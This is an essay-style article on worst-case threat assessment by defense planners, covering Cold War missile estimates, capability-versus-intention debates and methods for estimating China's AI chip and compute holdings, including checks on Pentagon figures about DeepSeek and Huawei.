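# Worst-case threat assessment by defense establishments facing rival AI

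## What it means to plan against the worst case

Worst-case threat assessment means judging a rival state by the strongest or most hostile form it might take, and setting one's own forces and budgets to match. Defense ministries have long done this with navies, bombers and missiles. In 2025 and 2026, American and Chinese officials are applying the same habits to each other's artificial intelligence. The practice appeals to planners because a country that prepares for too little may lose a war, while one that prepares for too much seems at first only to have wasted money. Its weakness is that possible threats have no natural upper limit, so somebody has to decide where to stop. Planners have kept to it in good economic times and bad, and it is an open question whether growing trade or greater openness between rivals has ever moved them away from it.

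### Capability and intention

A rival's capability is what its forces, industry and technology would let it do, whatever it wants. Its intention is what its leaders aim to do, now or later. Capability is usually easier to observe. A satellite can photograph a shipyard, but only a few people know about a plan for war, and they have every reason to mislead. Capability can still be misjudged, because governments also hide weapons they have and boast of weapons they lack.

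Robert McNamara, the American Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, kept his estimate of Soviet intentions separate from his plans. In his September 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence* (McNamara, 1967), he asked whether the Soviet Union was seeking a first-strike capability, meaning the power to destroy so much of the American nuclear force that the United States could not retaliate. He believed it was not, but he called the question "in a sense" irrelevant because the United States would keep its power to retaliate whatever Soviet leaders intended. In the same speech, he urged conservative estimates of intentions as well as capabilities, and said that security depended on "assuming a worst plausible case". Setting intentions aside therefore comes to much the same as assuming hostile ones. Whether planners are right to do so has long been disputed.

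### Three numbers for one fleet

Suppose a rival navy has 30 submarines and a government wants to know how many it will face in ten years. Its analysts can see one shipyard with two covered building halls. The yard has launched two boats a year for several years. If it continues at that rate and the navy retires none, the fleet will reach 50. That is the most likely estimate, meaning the number the evidence best supports.

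Engineers advise that the yard could launch four boats a year if both halls worked around the clock. That would give 70, which is the worst case, meaning the strongest rival that the assessor treats as possible. It is not a physical limit, since the rival could build a second yard, but the analysts have judged this too unlikely to include. A more anxious colleague might put the worst case at 90.

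Given these two estimates, the government must still decide how many anti-submarine frigates to order. If it needs two for every enemy submarine, it needs 100 frigates under the most likely estimate and 140 under the worst case. The difference of 40 ships comes entirely from doubt about one yard. The cabinet may settle on a threat of 60 submarines and pay for 120 frigates. Sixty is then the planning case, the level of threat against which a government sets its forces and budgets. Choosing it is a decision about money and risk, while the other two numbers are judgments about the rival. Strictly, worst-case planning means setting the planning case equal to the worst case, though people often use the phrase for any planning case above the most likely estimate.

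The example still depends on the rival's intentions. Its leaders have chosen to build two boats a year so far, but the yard could build four if they chose differently. Any forecast that runs ten years ahead includes a guess about future choices, even when the analysts believe they are only counting boats.

The Pentagon faced the same three numbers with Soviet missiles. In November 1965, American intelligence expected the Soviet Union to have 100–110 SS-9 and 200–250 SS-11 intercontinental missiles by mid-1968. A year later, it expected 130–140 and 320–400 by the same date. The combined forecast had risen by half, from 300–360 to 450–540. Yet McNamara reported in *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, written in late 1966, that the Soviet build-up had not exceeded the "higher than expected" case on which he had based the American program. The margin was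 sufficient, but a planner can always ensure that by making it wide enough.

How did officials construct such a case? A Pentagon description of the late 1960s, which the State Department's Office of the Historian has published, sets out the steps:

1. Analysts took the upper end of the intelligence projection for each element of the Soviet strategic forces, combined them, and calculated whether the planned American forces could still retaliate.
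2. They repeated the sum with the loss of major parts of the American force, in case of an unforeseen technical breakthrough.
3. They then invented a "greater-than-expected threat", a Soviet force designed specifically to take the American deterrent away, and worked out what the United States would have to develop, and how early it would have to start.

The first step is already more severe than it looks. If three elements were independent and each had a one in ten chance of reaching the top of its range, all three would do so one time in a thousand. They were not independent, and in one respect this made the combination even less likely. McNamara expected the highest number of missiles if the Soviets favored quantity and built the cheap SS-11, and the lowest if they favored quality and built the costly SS-9. They could not have both the most missiles and the best ones unless they found the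 money for both. But a general Soviet build-up could have pushed several elements up at once.

The same officials used worst-case assumptions only for deterrence, the one task in which they thought failure intolerable. When they asked how far American defenses could limit the damage from a nuclear war, they used likely scenarios.

### Who makes the estimates, and who uses them

In the United States, the work starts with agencies that collect intelligence. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, includes among these the National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and operates satellites, and the National Security Agency, which gathers signals intelligence. Other organizations use this intelligence to assess foreign forces. The Defense Intelligence Agency, with 16,500 employees, describes itself as the Pentagon's authority on strategic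 assessments that draw on all sources. The armed services also have their own analysts. The Navy's Office of Naval Intelligence, for instance, specializes in long-range threat analysis, which the Congressional Research Service notes can support weapons development.

The service that estimates the enemy's submarine force also wants to buy frigates to counter it. That is one reason outsiders ask how the service reached its estimates, though it does not make them wrong.

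Force planners use threat assessments to decide what to build, treasuries and budget offices use them to decide what the country can afford, and legislatures use them when they vote the money. The Pentagon description published by the Office of the Historian shows how estimates of Soviet forces shaped the American defense budget. Each year a board of the intelligence agencies issued the estimates, and a more detailed companion volume projected them ten years ahead with ranges of uncertainty. The Secretary of Defense's staff tested American forces against those ranges and drafted recommendations. The services and the Joint Chiefs of Staff commented on the draft, and the State Department and the Central Intelligence Agency commented on parts of it. The Secretary's final version was the basis for the budget that went to Congress, so legislators saw a request for missiles that was several decisions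 removed from the evidence about Soviet silos.

The process also has weaknesses at lower levels. Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), examined how information on foreign capabilities reaches the managers of large weapon programs. In *Defense Intelligence* (2016), it reported that the Pentagon had no certification for some of the staff who did this work.

Planners look so far ahead because weapons take so long to build. According to the GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026), the Pentagon's major programs now take more than 12 years on average to deliver a capability, and the GAO expects the figure to rise. A program that starts in 2026 and keeps to that average will deliver in about 2038. Its designers have to plan for what a rival will be able to do then and in the decades the weapon will serve, which no one can observe today. If they wait for proof of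 a threat, it may come too late for them to build a response in time. In 1966 McNamara thought the United States would probably detect Soviet tests of multiple warheads about two years before the weapon was ready. The Poseidon, the new American missile he proposed to speed up, was already in development and still would not be ready until the summer of 1970.

### Threat-based and capabilities-based planning

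The Pentagon distinguishes "threat-based" from "capabilities-based" planning, terms that can cause confusion here. Its 2001 *Quadrennial Defense Review Report*, issued under Secretary Donald Rumsfeld, announced a move from the first to the second. The department reasoned that nobody could know which state or group would threaten the United States decades later, but that planners could anticipate the means an enemy might use. It therefore wanted them to focus more on how an adversary might fight than on who it would be or where the fighting would occur.

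In *Analytic Architecture for Capabilities-Based Planning, Mission-System Analysis, and Transformation* (2002), a monograph that the research institute RAND prepared for the Pentagon, Paul Davis defined capabilities-based planning as planning under uncertainty for a wide range of challenges "while working within an economic framework". He said it was not a blank check, and he rejected the view that it was another name for worst-case planning, in which planners ignore who the enemy is and prepare for anything that anyone could do. The "capabilities" in the name are mainly what a planner's own forces must be able to do. Judging a rival by its capabilities is a separate practice, and a planner can do either without the other.

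Davis also thought the contrast between capabilities-based and "threat-based" planning was misleading, since nobody would spend nearly $400 billion a year against threats in the abstract. He objected to the older habit of planning around a "bounding threat", one or two detailed scenarios so demanding that forces able to meet them could supposedly meet everything else. This had worked tolerably well while the Soviet Union posed a challenge on land, at sea, in the air and in space. Later the Pentagon replaced the Soviet Union with Iraq and North Korea, and planners using the older method assumed larger versions of both threats than seemed likely to exist. A committee of the National Academies, which advise the American government on science, took a similar view in *Naval Analytical Capabilities* (2005), blaming the earlier approach more for its single scenarios than for its use of threats.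 The committee also noted that the government had no official definition of capabilities-based planning, which helps explain why people arguing about it misunderstood each other.

Davis illustrates the method with the task of stopping an invading army within about 100 kilometers. An army that meets little resistance on the ground covers 40 to 100 kilometers a day, so the defender's command, reconnaissance and strike forces must be working almost from the first day, or something must slow the invader down. The analyst then varies the warning time, the enemy's tactics and the help from allies to find the conditions under which the defense fails. Davis also used a scorecard with invented figures to compare a package of small bombs with an extra squadron of F-22 fighters. Each raised the overall score from 5.0 to 6.2, but the bombs cost $50 million and the fighters $600 million. A planner who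 thinks only of the worst case has no obvious reason to make that comparison, because every improvement against the worst case looks necessary.

*Capability Based Planning and the Death of Military Strategy* (USNI News, 2015) called the approach intellectually lazy because it excused planners from studying an actual adversary. The criticism has some merit, since without a named rival planners have no fleet to count and no most likely strength to estimate. By 2009 Robert Gates, Rumsfeld's successor, had gone back to scenarios about particular countries. *Threats or Capabilities?* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2009) regretted the change but concluded that neither method was good enough in its pure form. The dispute matters less than its intensity suggests for the assessment of a known rival such as China, because planners have already identified the rival and must still choose among a range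 of possible strengths.

### The security dilemma

When a state prepares for the worst a rival might do, the rival's planners can use those preparations as evidence in their own threat assessment. The political scientist Robert Jervis gave the classic account of this problem in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978). A security dilemma exists when the steps one state takes to protect itself make another less secure, and so prompt the other to arm. States have few protective measures that, like bars on the windows of a house, threaten only intruders.

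Jervis gives the example of Britain's navy, which had to be large enough to keep shipping lanes open and could therefore also raid coasts and cut off trade. When Germany began to build a powerful navy before the First World War, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would allow the German army to conquer Britain, whereas no British victory at sea would bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis thought Grey was half right, because the German fleet was a weapon against Britain, but the Royal Navy also threatened German colonies and trade, whether or not London meant any harm.

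Jervis also reprinted a British army memorandum of 1903 that shows how the reasoning can go wrong. The question was whether Britain should build a railway toward Seistan, near the border of Persia and Afghanistan, where Russia might build one too. The officer who wrote it considered three outcomes. If only Britain built, it would gain a defensive advantage; if only Russia built, Russia would gain an offensive one; if both built, the advantages would cancel out and the money would have been spent. He concluded that Britain should build. Jervis pointed out that the officer never mentioned the fourth outcome, in which neither side built and both kept their money.

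Jervis argued that the security dilemma is most severe for states that would suffer most if they trusted a rival that then took advantage of them. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea, so it could wait until an aggressor's intentions were clear. Austria had strong neighbors on every side and would already have been in grave danger by then.

### Why frontier AI is hard to assess

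Frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the programs that build them, fits the submarine example poorly. Civilian companies do most of the work, for civilian customers, so a count of military programs misses most of what a rival could draw on. A submarine has few uses, while the same AI model may write commercial software, translate documents, sort satellite images or look for weaknesses in an enemy's network, and its military value depends on whether the armed forces can put it to use. Outsiders may also not have seen the newest model, in which case tests of a published model show the minimum that the rival can do, and analysts have to guess at the maximum. The submarine estimates ranged from 50 to 70 because of doubt about one shipyard, but with AI the analyst may doubt how large the program is, what it is building and whether the product is a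 weapon at all.

An assessor of such a rival must first decide whether to judge it by capability or by intention. The assessor then measures the rival by its chips, computing power, talent and published models, and by what its armed forces write and buy. Washington and Beijing have published judgments of each other that show how this is done in practice. The assessor checks the result against the record of past estimates, weighs the harm of guessing too low against the harm of guessing too high, compares both sides' strengths and weaknesses, and decides how soon a major war could come. Finally, the assessor asks whether time, trade or inspection gives good reason to plan for less than the worst.

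## Deciding whether to judge a rival by capability or by intention

Assessors usually begin with capability because they can observe it, it changes slowly, and they can assess it without relying on anyone's word. These are good reasons when the rival's strength lies in tanks and warships, but weaker ones when it lies in software. Even with warships, assessors still have to give intention some weight.

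An estimate of a rival's fleet stays useful for longer than an estimate of its leader's intentions, because a navy needs years to build a submarine, while a leader can change his mind overnight or lose office. But a programmer can improve software in a day, and an assessment of what that software can do may go out of date just as fast.

Leaders also lie about their intentions. Bick and Potter (2026), in *Recalibrating U.S. Intelligence Strategy for an Uncertain Global Order*, recall that Vladimir Putin assured Barack Obama that Russia would not seize Crimea, and told the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, that he would pull back his troops days before he invaded Ukraine. They accept that American intelligence agencies, with limited staff and attention, had good reason to give more weight to forces than to speeches. But they think discounting speeches has become riskier, because institutions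 restrain leaders less than they did, the balance of power is shifting, and more states are under the personal rule of one leader, whose public statements increasingly commit him to act. They also note that leaders who mislead others about timing and methods are often consistent about their aims. In the 2010s, for example, Chinese leaders called for self-reliance in semiconductors and artificial intelligence. Many analysts dismissed the goal because they assumed that China could not or would not bear the cost, but China went on to make its own 7-nanometer chips. Taking China at its word would have given a higher and more accurate estimate. However, Bick and Potter chose their examples knowing how they ended, and they do not count the ambitious speeches that led to nothing.

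An assessor also cannot tell from capability alone which armed states to worry about. British and French nuclear missiles could destroy American cities, but the Pentagon does not size its forces against them. *War Is in the Error Term* argues that a theory cannot explain why states with similar power behave differently if it gives them all the same motives.

### Whether anyone can know a rival's intentions

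The political scientist John Mearsheimer argues that the only safe way for a careful state to judge a rival is by its power. Intentions are "impossible to divine with 100 percent certainty", he wrote in an article that Brooks quotes in *Dueling Realisms* (1997), and a state that is benign one day may be malign the next. No world government will protect a state that guesses wrong. In *The Tragedy of Great Power Politics* (2001), he therefore held that states must "assume the worst" about their adversaries. Yarhi-Milo (2013) summarizes this reasoning in *In the Eye of the Beholder* as the view that how aggressive a state can or will be depends essentially on how powerful it is.

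Rosato (2014), in *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers*, defended this position against scholars who thought a state's domestic character or conduct could reveal what it wanted. He found neither reliable. *Why the United States and China Are on a Collision Course*, a policy brief based on the article, argues that because neither country can be confident the other is peaceful, each feels compelled to strengthen its forces and alliances, which alarms the other. In a later book, Rosato reexamined pairs of states that had supposedly trusted each other, including Britain and the United States during their rapprochement and the two superpowers at the end of the Cold War. He concluded that they had still mistrusted each other and competed for advantage. This is evidence that trust between great powers is never complete, but it does not show that these states learned nothing about each other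 or that each planned for the worst.

Andrew Kydd and Charles Glaser hold that a state's actions reveal something about its intentions when an aggressive state would lose too much by faking them. Suppose a planner thinks a rival is equally likely to be peaceful or aggressive, and the rival promises peace. If nine in ten states of either kind would make that promise, the planner has learned nothing. The rival then withdraws its army from a neighboring country. If six in ten peaceful states would do this but only one in ten aggressive ones, the chance that the rival is aggressive falls from one in two to one in seven. Conversely, Glaser argues that a military build-up can convince others that a state is more dangerous than they had believed.

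The weak point is the planner's guess about what an aggressive state would do. If a more suspicious planner thinks that five in ten aggressive states would withdraw to deceive, the chance of aggression falls only from 50 percent to about 45, and the rival has given up its position for little gain. Mearsheimer's point about change also still applies, since a withdrawal ordered by today's leader does not bind the next one. Gestures that are slow to reverse, such as scrapping missiles, best outlast a change of leader, and they reassure mainly because they reduce capability.

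Glaser, Kydd and colleagues (2015) replied to Rosato in *Correspondence*, and the two sides still disagree. They are partly answering different questions. Rosato asks whether a state can be confident of a rival's intentions, while the theory of costly signals requires only that the state can improve its guess about them.

### Possibility and probability

A planner who has brought the chance of aggression down to one in seven must still decide how much to do about it. Brooks divided realists, the scholars who explain world politics by competition between states, by how they think states make this decision. Neorealists such as Kenneth Waltz and Mearsheimer assume that states respond to the mere possibility of attack. The rival view, which Brooks called postclassical realism and drew largely from the work of Robert Gilpin, is that states respond to its probability.

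Brooks found three reasons for the neorealist assumption that states plan for the worst: war can destroy a state, intentions are uncertain and changeable, and only a state's own defenses give it any assurance against attack. He thought these reasons explained why a government might be cautious, but did not compel it to plan for the worst. Neorealists attribute states' behavior to the absence of a world government, but Brooks argued that their theory depends mostly on an unstated belief that states are extremely fearful.

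The neorealist view has been compared to the rule that decision theorists call minimax, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. The rule ignores likelihood, so a government that followed it strictly would buy the same protection against an attack with one chance in ten as against one with one chance in ten million. Under the more usual rule of expected utility, a government weights each outcome by its probability and considers what else it could do with the money. It may then give up some military readiness for a large economic gain, particularly since a bigger economy can pay for stronger forces later. Neorealists expect states to choose readiness whenever the two conflict, and think that a state that chooses otherwise will suffer for it.

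Brooks tested the two views against events after the Cold War. Neorealists expected Germany and Japan to arm to balance the United States, but German defense spending fell every year after 1990 and the Japanese cabinet approved cuts in 1995. Brooks acknowledged that it might be too soon to judge. Ukraine was a clearer case. It had inherited Soviet nuclear weapons and had border disputes with a much stronger Russia, and in 1993 Mearsheimer predicted that it would keep the weapons. Keeping them would have cost a great deal in maintenance and in lost trade and aid. The United States pledged over $900 million to Ukraine for giving them up, and Russia offered to forgive its oil and gas debts. The last of some 1,900 warheads left for Russia in June 1996.

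Mearsheimer's prediction about Ukraine was wrong, but after Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and launched a full invasion in 2022, Ukrainians had reason to ask whether his advice had been right. A government can weigh the probabilities sensibly and still face an unlikely outcome. Brooks's evidence therefore weakens worst-case reasoning more as a description of how states behave than as advice.

### What leaders and intelligence agencies relied on

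If past governments followed Mearsheimer's advice, their records should show officials inferring intentions from military strength. Yarhi-Milo looked for this in more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports, and interviewed former officials. Her three cases were British assessments of Nazi Germany from 1934 to 1939, and American assessments of the Soviet Union during Jimmy Carter's presidency and during Ronald Reagan's second term.

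Yarhi-Milo compared three explanations of how observers infer a rival's intentions. According to the capabilities thesis, they rely on the growth or decline of its forces. According to the behavior thesis, they rely on its costly actions, such as invasions, withdrawals and binding treaties. According to her own selective attention thesis, leaders give most weight to vivid evidence, above all their personal meetings with the rival's leaders, and to whatever fits their existing theories, while intelligence organizations give most weight to the subject they know best, usually the rival's weapons. For each case she checked whether judgments changed with the supposed evidence and whether officials cited that evidence at the time.

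Sir Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, had decided by mid-1934 that Hitler meant to overturn the settlement in eastern Europe. He based this on Germany's conduct and on what Hitler and other Germans said and wrote. Prime Minister Neville Chamberlain relied on his own meetings with Hitler, and in September 1938 he wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Chamberlain changed his mind only when Germany invaded the rest of Czechoslovakia in March 1939.

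The British Chiefs of Staff seldom discussed German intentions. When they did, they reasoned that Germany would not risk war until its forces were strong enough, and in April 1938 they estimated that it would not be ready before January 1942. War began in September 1939. Judging by capability can therefore make an assessor too hopeful as well as too fearful, because the rival may be willing to fight before the assessor thinks it is ready.

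The Soviet Union built up its forces throughout Carter's presidency. American officials thought that by 1980 or 1981 it would be able to destroy about four-fifths of the Minuteman missile silos. Yet neither Carter nor his two main advisers cited the build-up to explain what Soviet leaders wanted. In February 1978 Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, sent Carter a table that sorted Soviet conduct into benign, neutral and malignant, but left out weapons. Brzezinski decided early that Soviet interventions in Africa were part of a larger plan. Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, thought the Soviets were taking opportunities as they arose, and he regarded even the invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979 as an aberration. The invasion was decisive for Carter. He had met the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, in Vienna that June and believed they understood each other, and he took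 Brezhnev's excuse for the invasion as an insult to his intelligence.

The intelligence agencies also disagreed with one another. The State Department's intelligence bureau and the Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union opportunistic, while the Defense Intelligence Agency and the armed services' own agencies thought it expansionist. But they all based their arguments on Soviet strength. A 1979 estimate, for instance, predicted that Soviet leaders would probably try to extract political advantage from their military superiority as they saw it grow.

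Reagan began his second term convinced that the Soviet Union was bent on expansion. By mid-1988 he and his secretary of state, George Shultz, had changed their minds. Mikhail Gorbachev had accepted a treaty on intermediate-range missiles, begun to withdraw from Afghanistan and proposed competitive elections, all of which required real sacrifice. Reagan was also moved by things that required little sacrifice from Gorbachev. The two men came close to friendship over four summits, and some people on lists Reagan had handed over began to receive exit permits. Caspar Weinberger, secretary of defense for most of this period, saw the same treaty and withdrawal and concluded nothing from them about Soviet aims.

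In their joint estimates, the agencies continued to treat Gorbachev's initiatives as tactics until mid-1989. Five days after the Berlin Wall fell that November, they still warned of a possible unprovoked attack on Western Europe. They had overestimated Soviet strategic forces in the 1980s, which encouraged them to overstate Soviet hostility. They did not always notice that their reasoning was circular, since they used assumptions about Soviet intentions to project future forces and then inferred intentions from those projections.

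The capabilities thesis thus described the agencies better than the leaders, whom it described poorly. The behavior thesis did not fit the agencies. It explained some of the leaders' changes of mind, but not why colleagues drew opposite conclusions from the same invasion or withdrawal. These findings are a problem for the theory of costly signals, because a rival may sacrifice a great deal to make a gesture that its intended audience ignores. They are equally a problem for the view that governments assume the worst, since most of these leaders did not.

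Leaders did not base their view of Soviet intentions on the agencies' formal estimates in either American case. The Pentagon, however, had used such estimates to plan its forces since at least the 1960s. A president could therefore come to trust a rival while his defense planners still worked from an estimate based on distrust.

Three cases are too few to show how governments behave in general. In each, a Western democracy was judging a dictatorship, because other archives hold too little for a comparable study. The results are therefore weak evidence of how Chinese officials judge the United States. Yarhi-Milo did not ask whether the observers were right. In Britain, the Foreign Office was mainly responsible for political intelligence, so the Chiefs of Staff may have counted weapons partly because that was their job, and she drew no firm conclusion about them. The capabilities thesis and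 her own thesis predict much the same conduct by intelligence agencies, so they can be distinguished only by comparing the agencies with the leaders. Finally, all three rivals had forces that analysts could count.

### Expertise, blame and budgets

Yarhi-Milo attributes the agencies' heavy reliance on weapons mainly to expertise. Armed forces live in identifiable bases, come in large numbers and have to exercise from time to time, so agencies can follow them for years. George Tenet, a former director of Central Intelligence, said that from the mid-1960s his predecessors knew roughly how many Soviet aircraft and warheads there were, and where, but not why the Soviets needed so many. When a president asks about intentions, the agency therefore answers with what it knows about weapons.

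Fear of blame pushes threat estimates upward. In *Thoughts on Threat Assessment in Cyberspace* (2012), Lin cites the political scientist Robert Mandel's observation that worst-case planning became especially common in the American government after the September 2001 attacks, because officials believed that the intelligence agencies had underestimated Al Qaeda. Lin adds that many analysts feel obliged to tell policymakers how bad things could get. Policymakers also tend to regard an assessment full of doubt as useless, which gives analysts a reason to leave the doubt out, and a minister can then mistake an upper limit for a forecast.

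Outsiders most readily suspect that budget interests drive military threat estimates, and the evidence is mixed. The military agencies took a darker view of the Soviet Union in the 1970s than the State Department or the Central Intelligence Agency, and Yarhi-Milo accepts that bureaucratic interests sometimes influenced their estimates. But in the 1930s the Foreign Office, which bought no ships or aircraft, was more alarmed about German intentions than the Chiefs of Staff. Weinberger and Vance both kept their opinions long after they left their departments. Budget interests may raise an agency's estimate, but they do not explain why agencies that buy no weapons also judge a rival by its weapons.

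### When information is scarce

Lin thinks analysts are most likely to exaggerate when they have little hard information, because nothing then contradicts the most pessimistic interpretation. He considers cyberspace an extreme case. An analyst who has never seen a rival's new tank still knows that it will not cross rough ground at 100 miles an hour. No such limits apply to hostile software, which an analyst can understand only by examining its code. The Slammer worm of 2003 infected more than 90 percent of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. It would have spread faster without a fault in its random number generator that only people who inspected the code could know about.

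Lin also explains why counting a rival's software or staff is a poor way to measure its capability. A rival can copy software at no cost, so the number of copies doesn't indicate its strength. The number of trained staff is little better, since the best programmers are more than ten times as productive as the worst. Without a good measure, analysts tend to assume that the rival has every weapon it could have and uses each one perfectly. They know their own side's defenses, however, and assume that these will perform at their average level. The rival will therefore always look stronger, even if the two sides are equal.

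Much of this applies to AI. A trained model is software, so a rival can copy it, and a photograph of a laboratory reveals almost nothing about what the model inside can do. But developers need many specialized chips and a great deal of electricity to train and run the most capable models, and outsiders can estimate both. Companies also advertise their models, and some publish them in full, which lets foreign analysts examine the models themselves, as Lin thought necessary. Outsiders know least about unreleased models and how armed forces use AI. If Lin is right, estimates of these are the most likely to drift toward the worst case.

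Ignorance can also lead observers to underestimate a rival. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, its performance surprised many observers, who had expected less. Bick and Potter use the episode to argue that relative strength becomes harder to judge as competitors draw level, because small shifts in money or talent can then produce advances that traditional intelligence methods fail to predict. Lin himself thought the cyber threat to the United States was serious and that its adversaries' intentions might be as bad as a worst-case assessment would suggest. He argued that policymakers who believe this should spend more on recovering from attacks and working without the damaged systems, since stronger defenses may not keep the attacker out.

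### Which reasons depend on the economy

Of the reasons for worst-case assessment, budget interest depends most directly on economic conditions, though it can favor a high threat estimate in good times and bad. A graver threat helps each service defend its share when money is short, and the treasury has less reason to challenge a high estimate when money is plentiful. Economic conditions also affect how much risk a government will accept. Brooks expected states with the tightest resources to be the most willing to give up military readiness for economic gain, as Ukraine did. Such a government may plan for a less severe threat even if it thinks its rival is just as dangerous as before.

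Agencies that know most about weapons will keep reasoning from weapons whether the economy is growing or shrinking, because prosperity does not make a rival's intentions easier to read or analysts less afraid of missing an attack. Analysts do consider the rival's own economy, but suspicious ones can find grounds for worry whether it is strong or weak. A rich rival can buy more weapons. When the Soviet Union was in economic trouble in the late 1980s, American agencies concluded that Gorbachev was seeking a pause in which to rebuild its strength.

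## Estimating a rival's AI capability from chips, compute, talent and models

Assessors cannot count a rival's AI capability as they would count ships, so they estimate it in steps. They first estimate how many AI accelerators, or chips built for the calculations AI models need, the rival has. They then estimate how much compute, or processing power, those chips supply in practice and what the rival's engineers could train with it. They also test the models the rival has published. Each step requires a guess, and an early error affects every later step.

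### Counting the chips

China imports AI accelerators legally, smuggles them, makes its own, and rents time on chips in foreign data centers. Because the chips differ greatly in computing power, analysts convert them to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic by that of Nvidia's H100. Nvidia, an American company, has never been free to sell the H100 to China.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, a two-part newsletter analysis from 2026, estimates China's total compute at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent confidence range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million.

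| Source of compute | Median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 |

*Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, puts Google alone at about 5 million, more than the top of the range for all of China.

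The second part of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* starts instead from the computing work that Chinese AI companies need to do, and also reaches about 2.8 million. The two writers worked separately and compared notes only afterwards, which makes the figure somewhat more credible, but they were confident only that it was right to within an order of magnitude.

Legal imports are the easiest to count because the sellers publish accounts, but one licensing decision could make the total outdated within months. When ChinaTalk made its count, Chinese orders for Nvidia's H200 were still in doubt. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* puts that chip's processing power at more than six times that of the H20, the weaker model that Nvidia designed for China.

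Measuring compute in H100-equivalents can mislead. Chinese buyers acquired about 1.5 million H20s, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is slow at arithmetic. But the H20 has plenty of fast memory, and according to ChinaTalk, it arguably outperforms the H100 at inference, which means running a finished model to answer requests. The 224,000 figure is therefore suitable for estimating what China can train, but too low for estimating how widely China could use its models.

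Smugglers do not publish records of their trade, so Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. The first method started with allegations in indictments and news reports, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Epoch lowered this figure to account for false allegations and chips that never reached China, then raised it to account for undetected smuggling. It assumed that between 10 and 80 percent of the smuggling had been detected, partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second method multiplied the number of dealers in China, where selling these chips is legal and dealers look openly for customers, by the volume each sold. The first method gave a median of about 530,000 H100-equivalents and the second about 700,000. Epoch's combined estimate is 660,000, with a 90 percent range of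 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Most of that range exists because the detection rate is unknown, so a single new case can shift the estimate. After American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro with diverting $2.5 billion in Nvidia chips, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* page added evidence from trade statistics. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. The gap is consistent with smuggling, although two countries' trade figures can also differ for more ordinary reasons.

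### Checking two of the Pentagon's figures

The Pentagon reports to Congress each year on China's military, in what is usually called the China Military Power Report. The latest edition, the Department of War's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025), states that DeepSeek and its parent, the hedge fund High-Flyer, stockpiled about 50,000 Hopper-series GPUs "of various types". Nvidia's accelerators are usually called GPUs (graphics processing units), and Hopper is the generation that includes the H100. The report also states that the Chinese company Huawei used shell companies to obtain about two million Ascend 910B logic dies from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC. A die is the piece of silicon that holds a chip's circuits, and Ascend is Huawei's line of accelerators.

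The consultancy SemiAnalysis had already published the figure of 50,000 in January 2025, in *DeepSeek Debates* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025). SemiAnalysis relied on anonymous industry sources, according to *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a study by the Washington research institute CSIS. The Pentagon names no source, so readers cannot tell whether it confirmed the number from its own intelligence or repeated SemiAnalysis's figure, in which case both would rest on the same anonymous sources.

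Patel and colleagues warned against treating 50,000 Hopper GPUs as 50,000 H100s, as some people had done. The chief executive of the American company Scale AI had said on television that DeepSeek had 50,000 H100s, which heise online's *DeepSeek* suggests was a misunderstanding. heise online lists 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s and 30,000 H20s. The H800 has the H100's arithmetic speed but slower connections to other chips. At ChinaTalk's conversion rates, the whole stock is equivalent to about 24,500 H100s. High-Flyer also used some of the chips for trading.

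Another check is a leaked transcript in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly said the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 Nvidia H-series GPUs, most of which had arrived in the previous two months, according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Founder Says China's Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. OKdiario's *DeepSeek pone cifras a la brecha tecnológica con EEUU* dates the conversation to May 2026 and notes that DeepSeek has not confirmed the transcript. Fan and Li (2026), in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*, reported that the company suspended a fundraising round days after the remarks spread, which suggests the remarks were at least close to the truth.

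If the transcript is accurate, DeepSeek had fewer than 10,000 equivalents before the spring of 2026. High-Flyer may have held the rest, or some of the H20s may never have arrived. Liang also had reasons to give a low figure. He was talking to investors about a shortage of compute, and as CSIS points out, a Chinese company that said it owned H100s would be admitting that it broke American law. But on either account, 50,000 H100s is too high by at least a factor of two.

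The Pentagon gives no source for the two million dies either, but the figure can be roughly checked against the number of processors China has acquired. ChinaTalk, using Epoch's data, estimates that number at about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs and 650,000 Ascend 910Cs. A 910B contains one die and a 910C two, so these processors would have needed 1.9 million. That makes the Pentagon's figure plausible but doesn't confirm it, because Chinese factories also make Ascend dies and some of TSMC's may have been faulty or still in storage. The number of dies is also only an upper limit on the number of working processors, since each die needs high-bandwidth memory and Huawei had stockpiled only about a year's supply.

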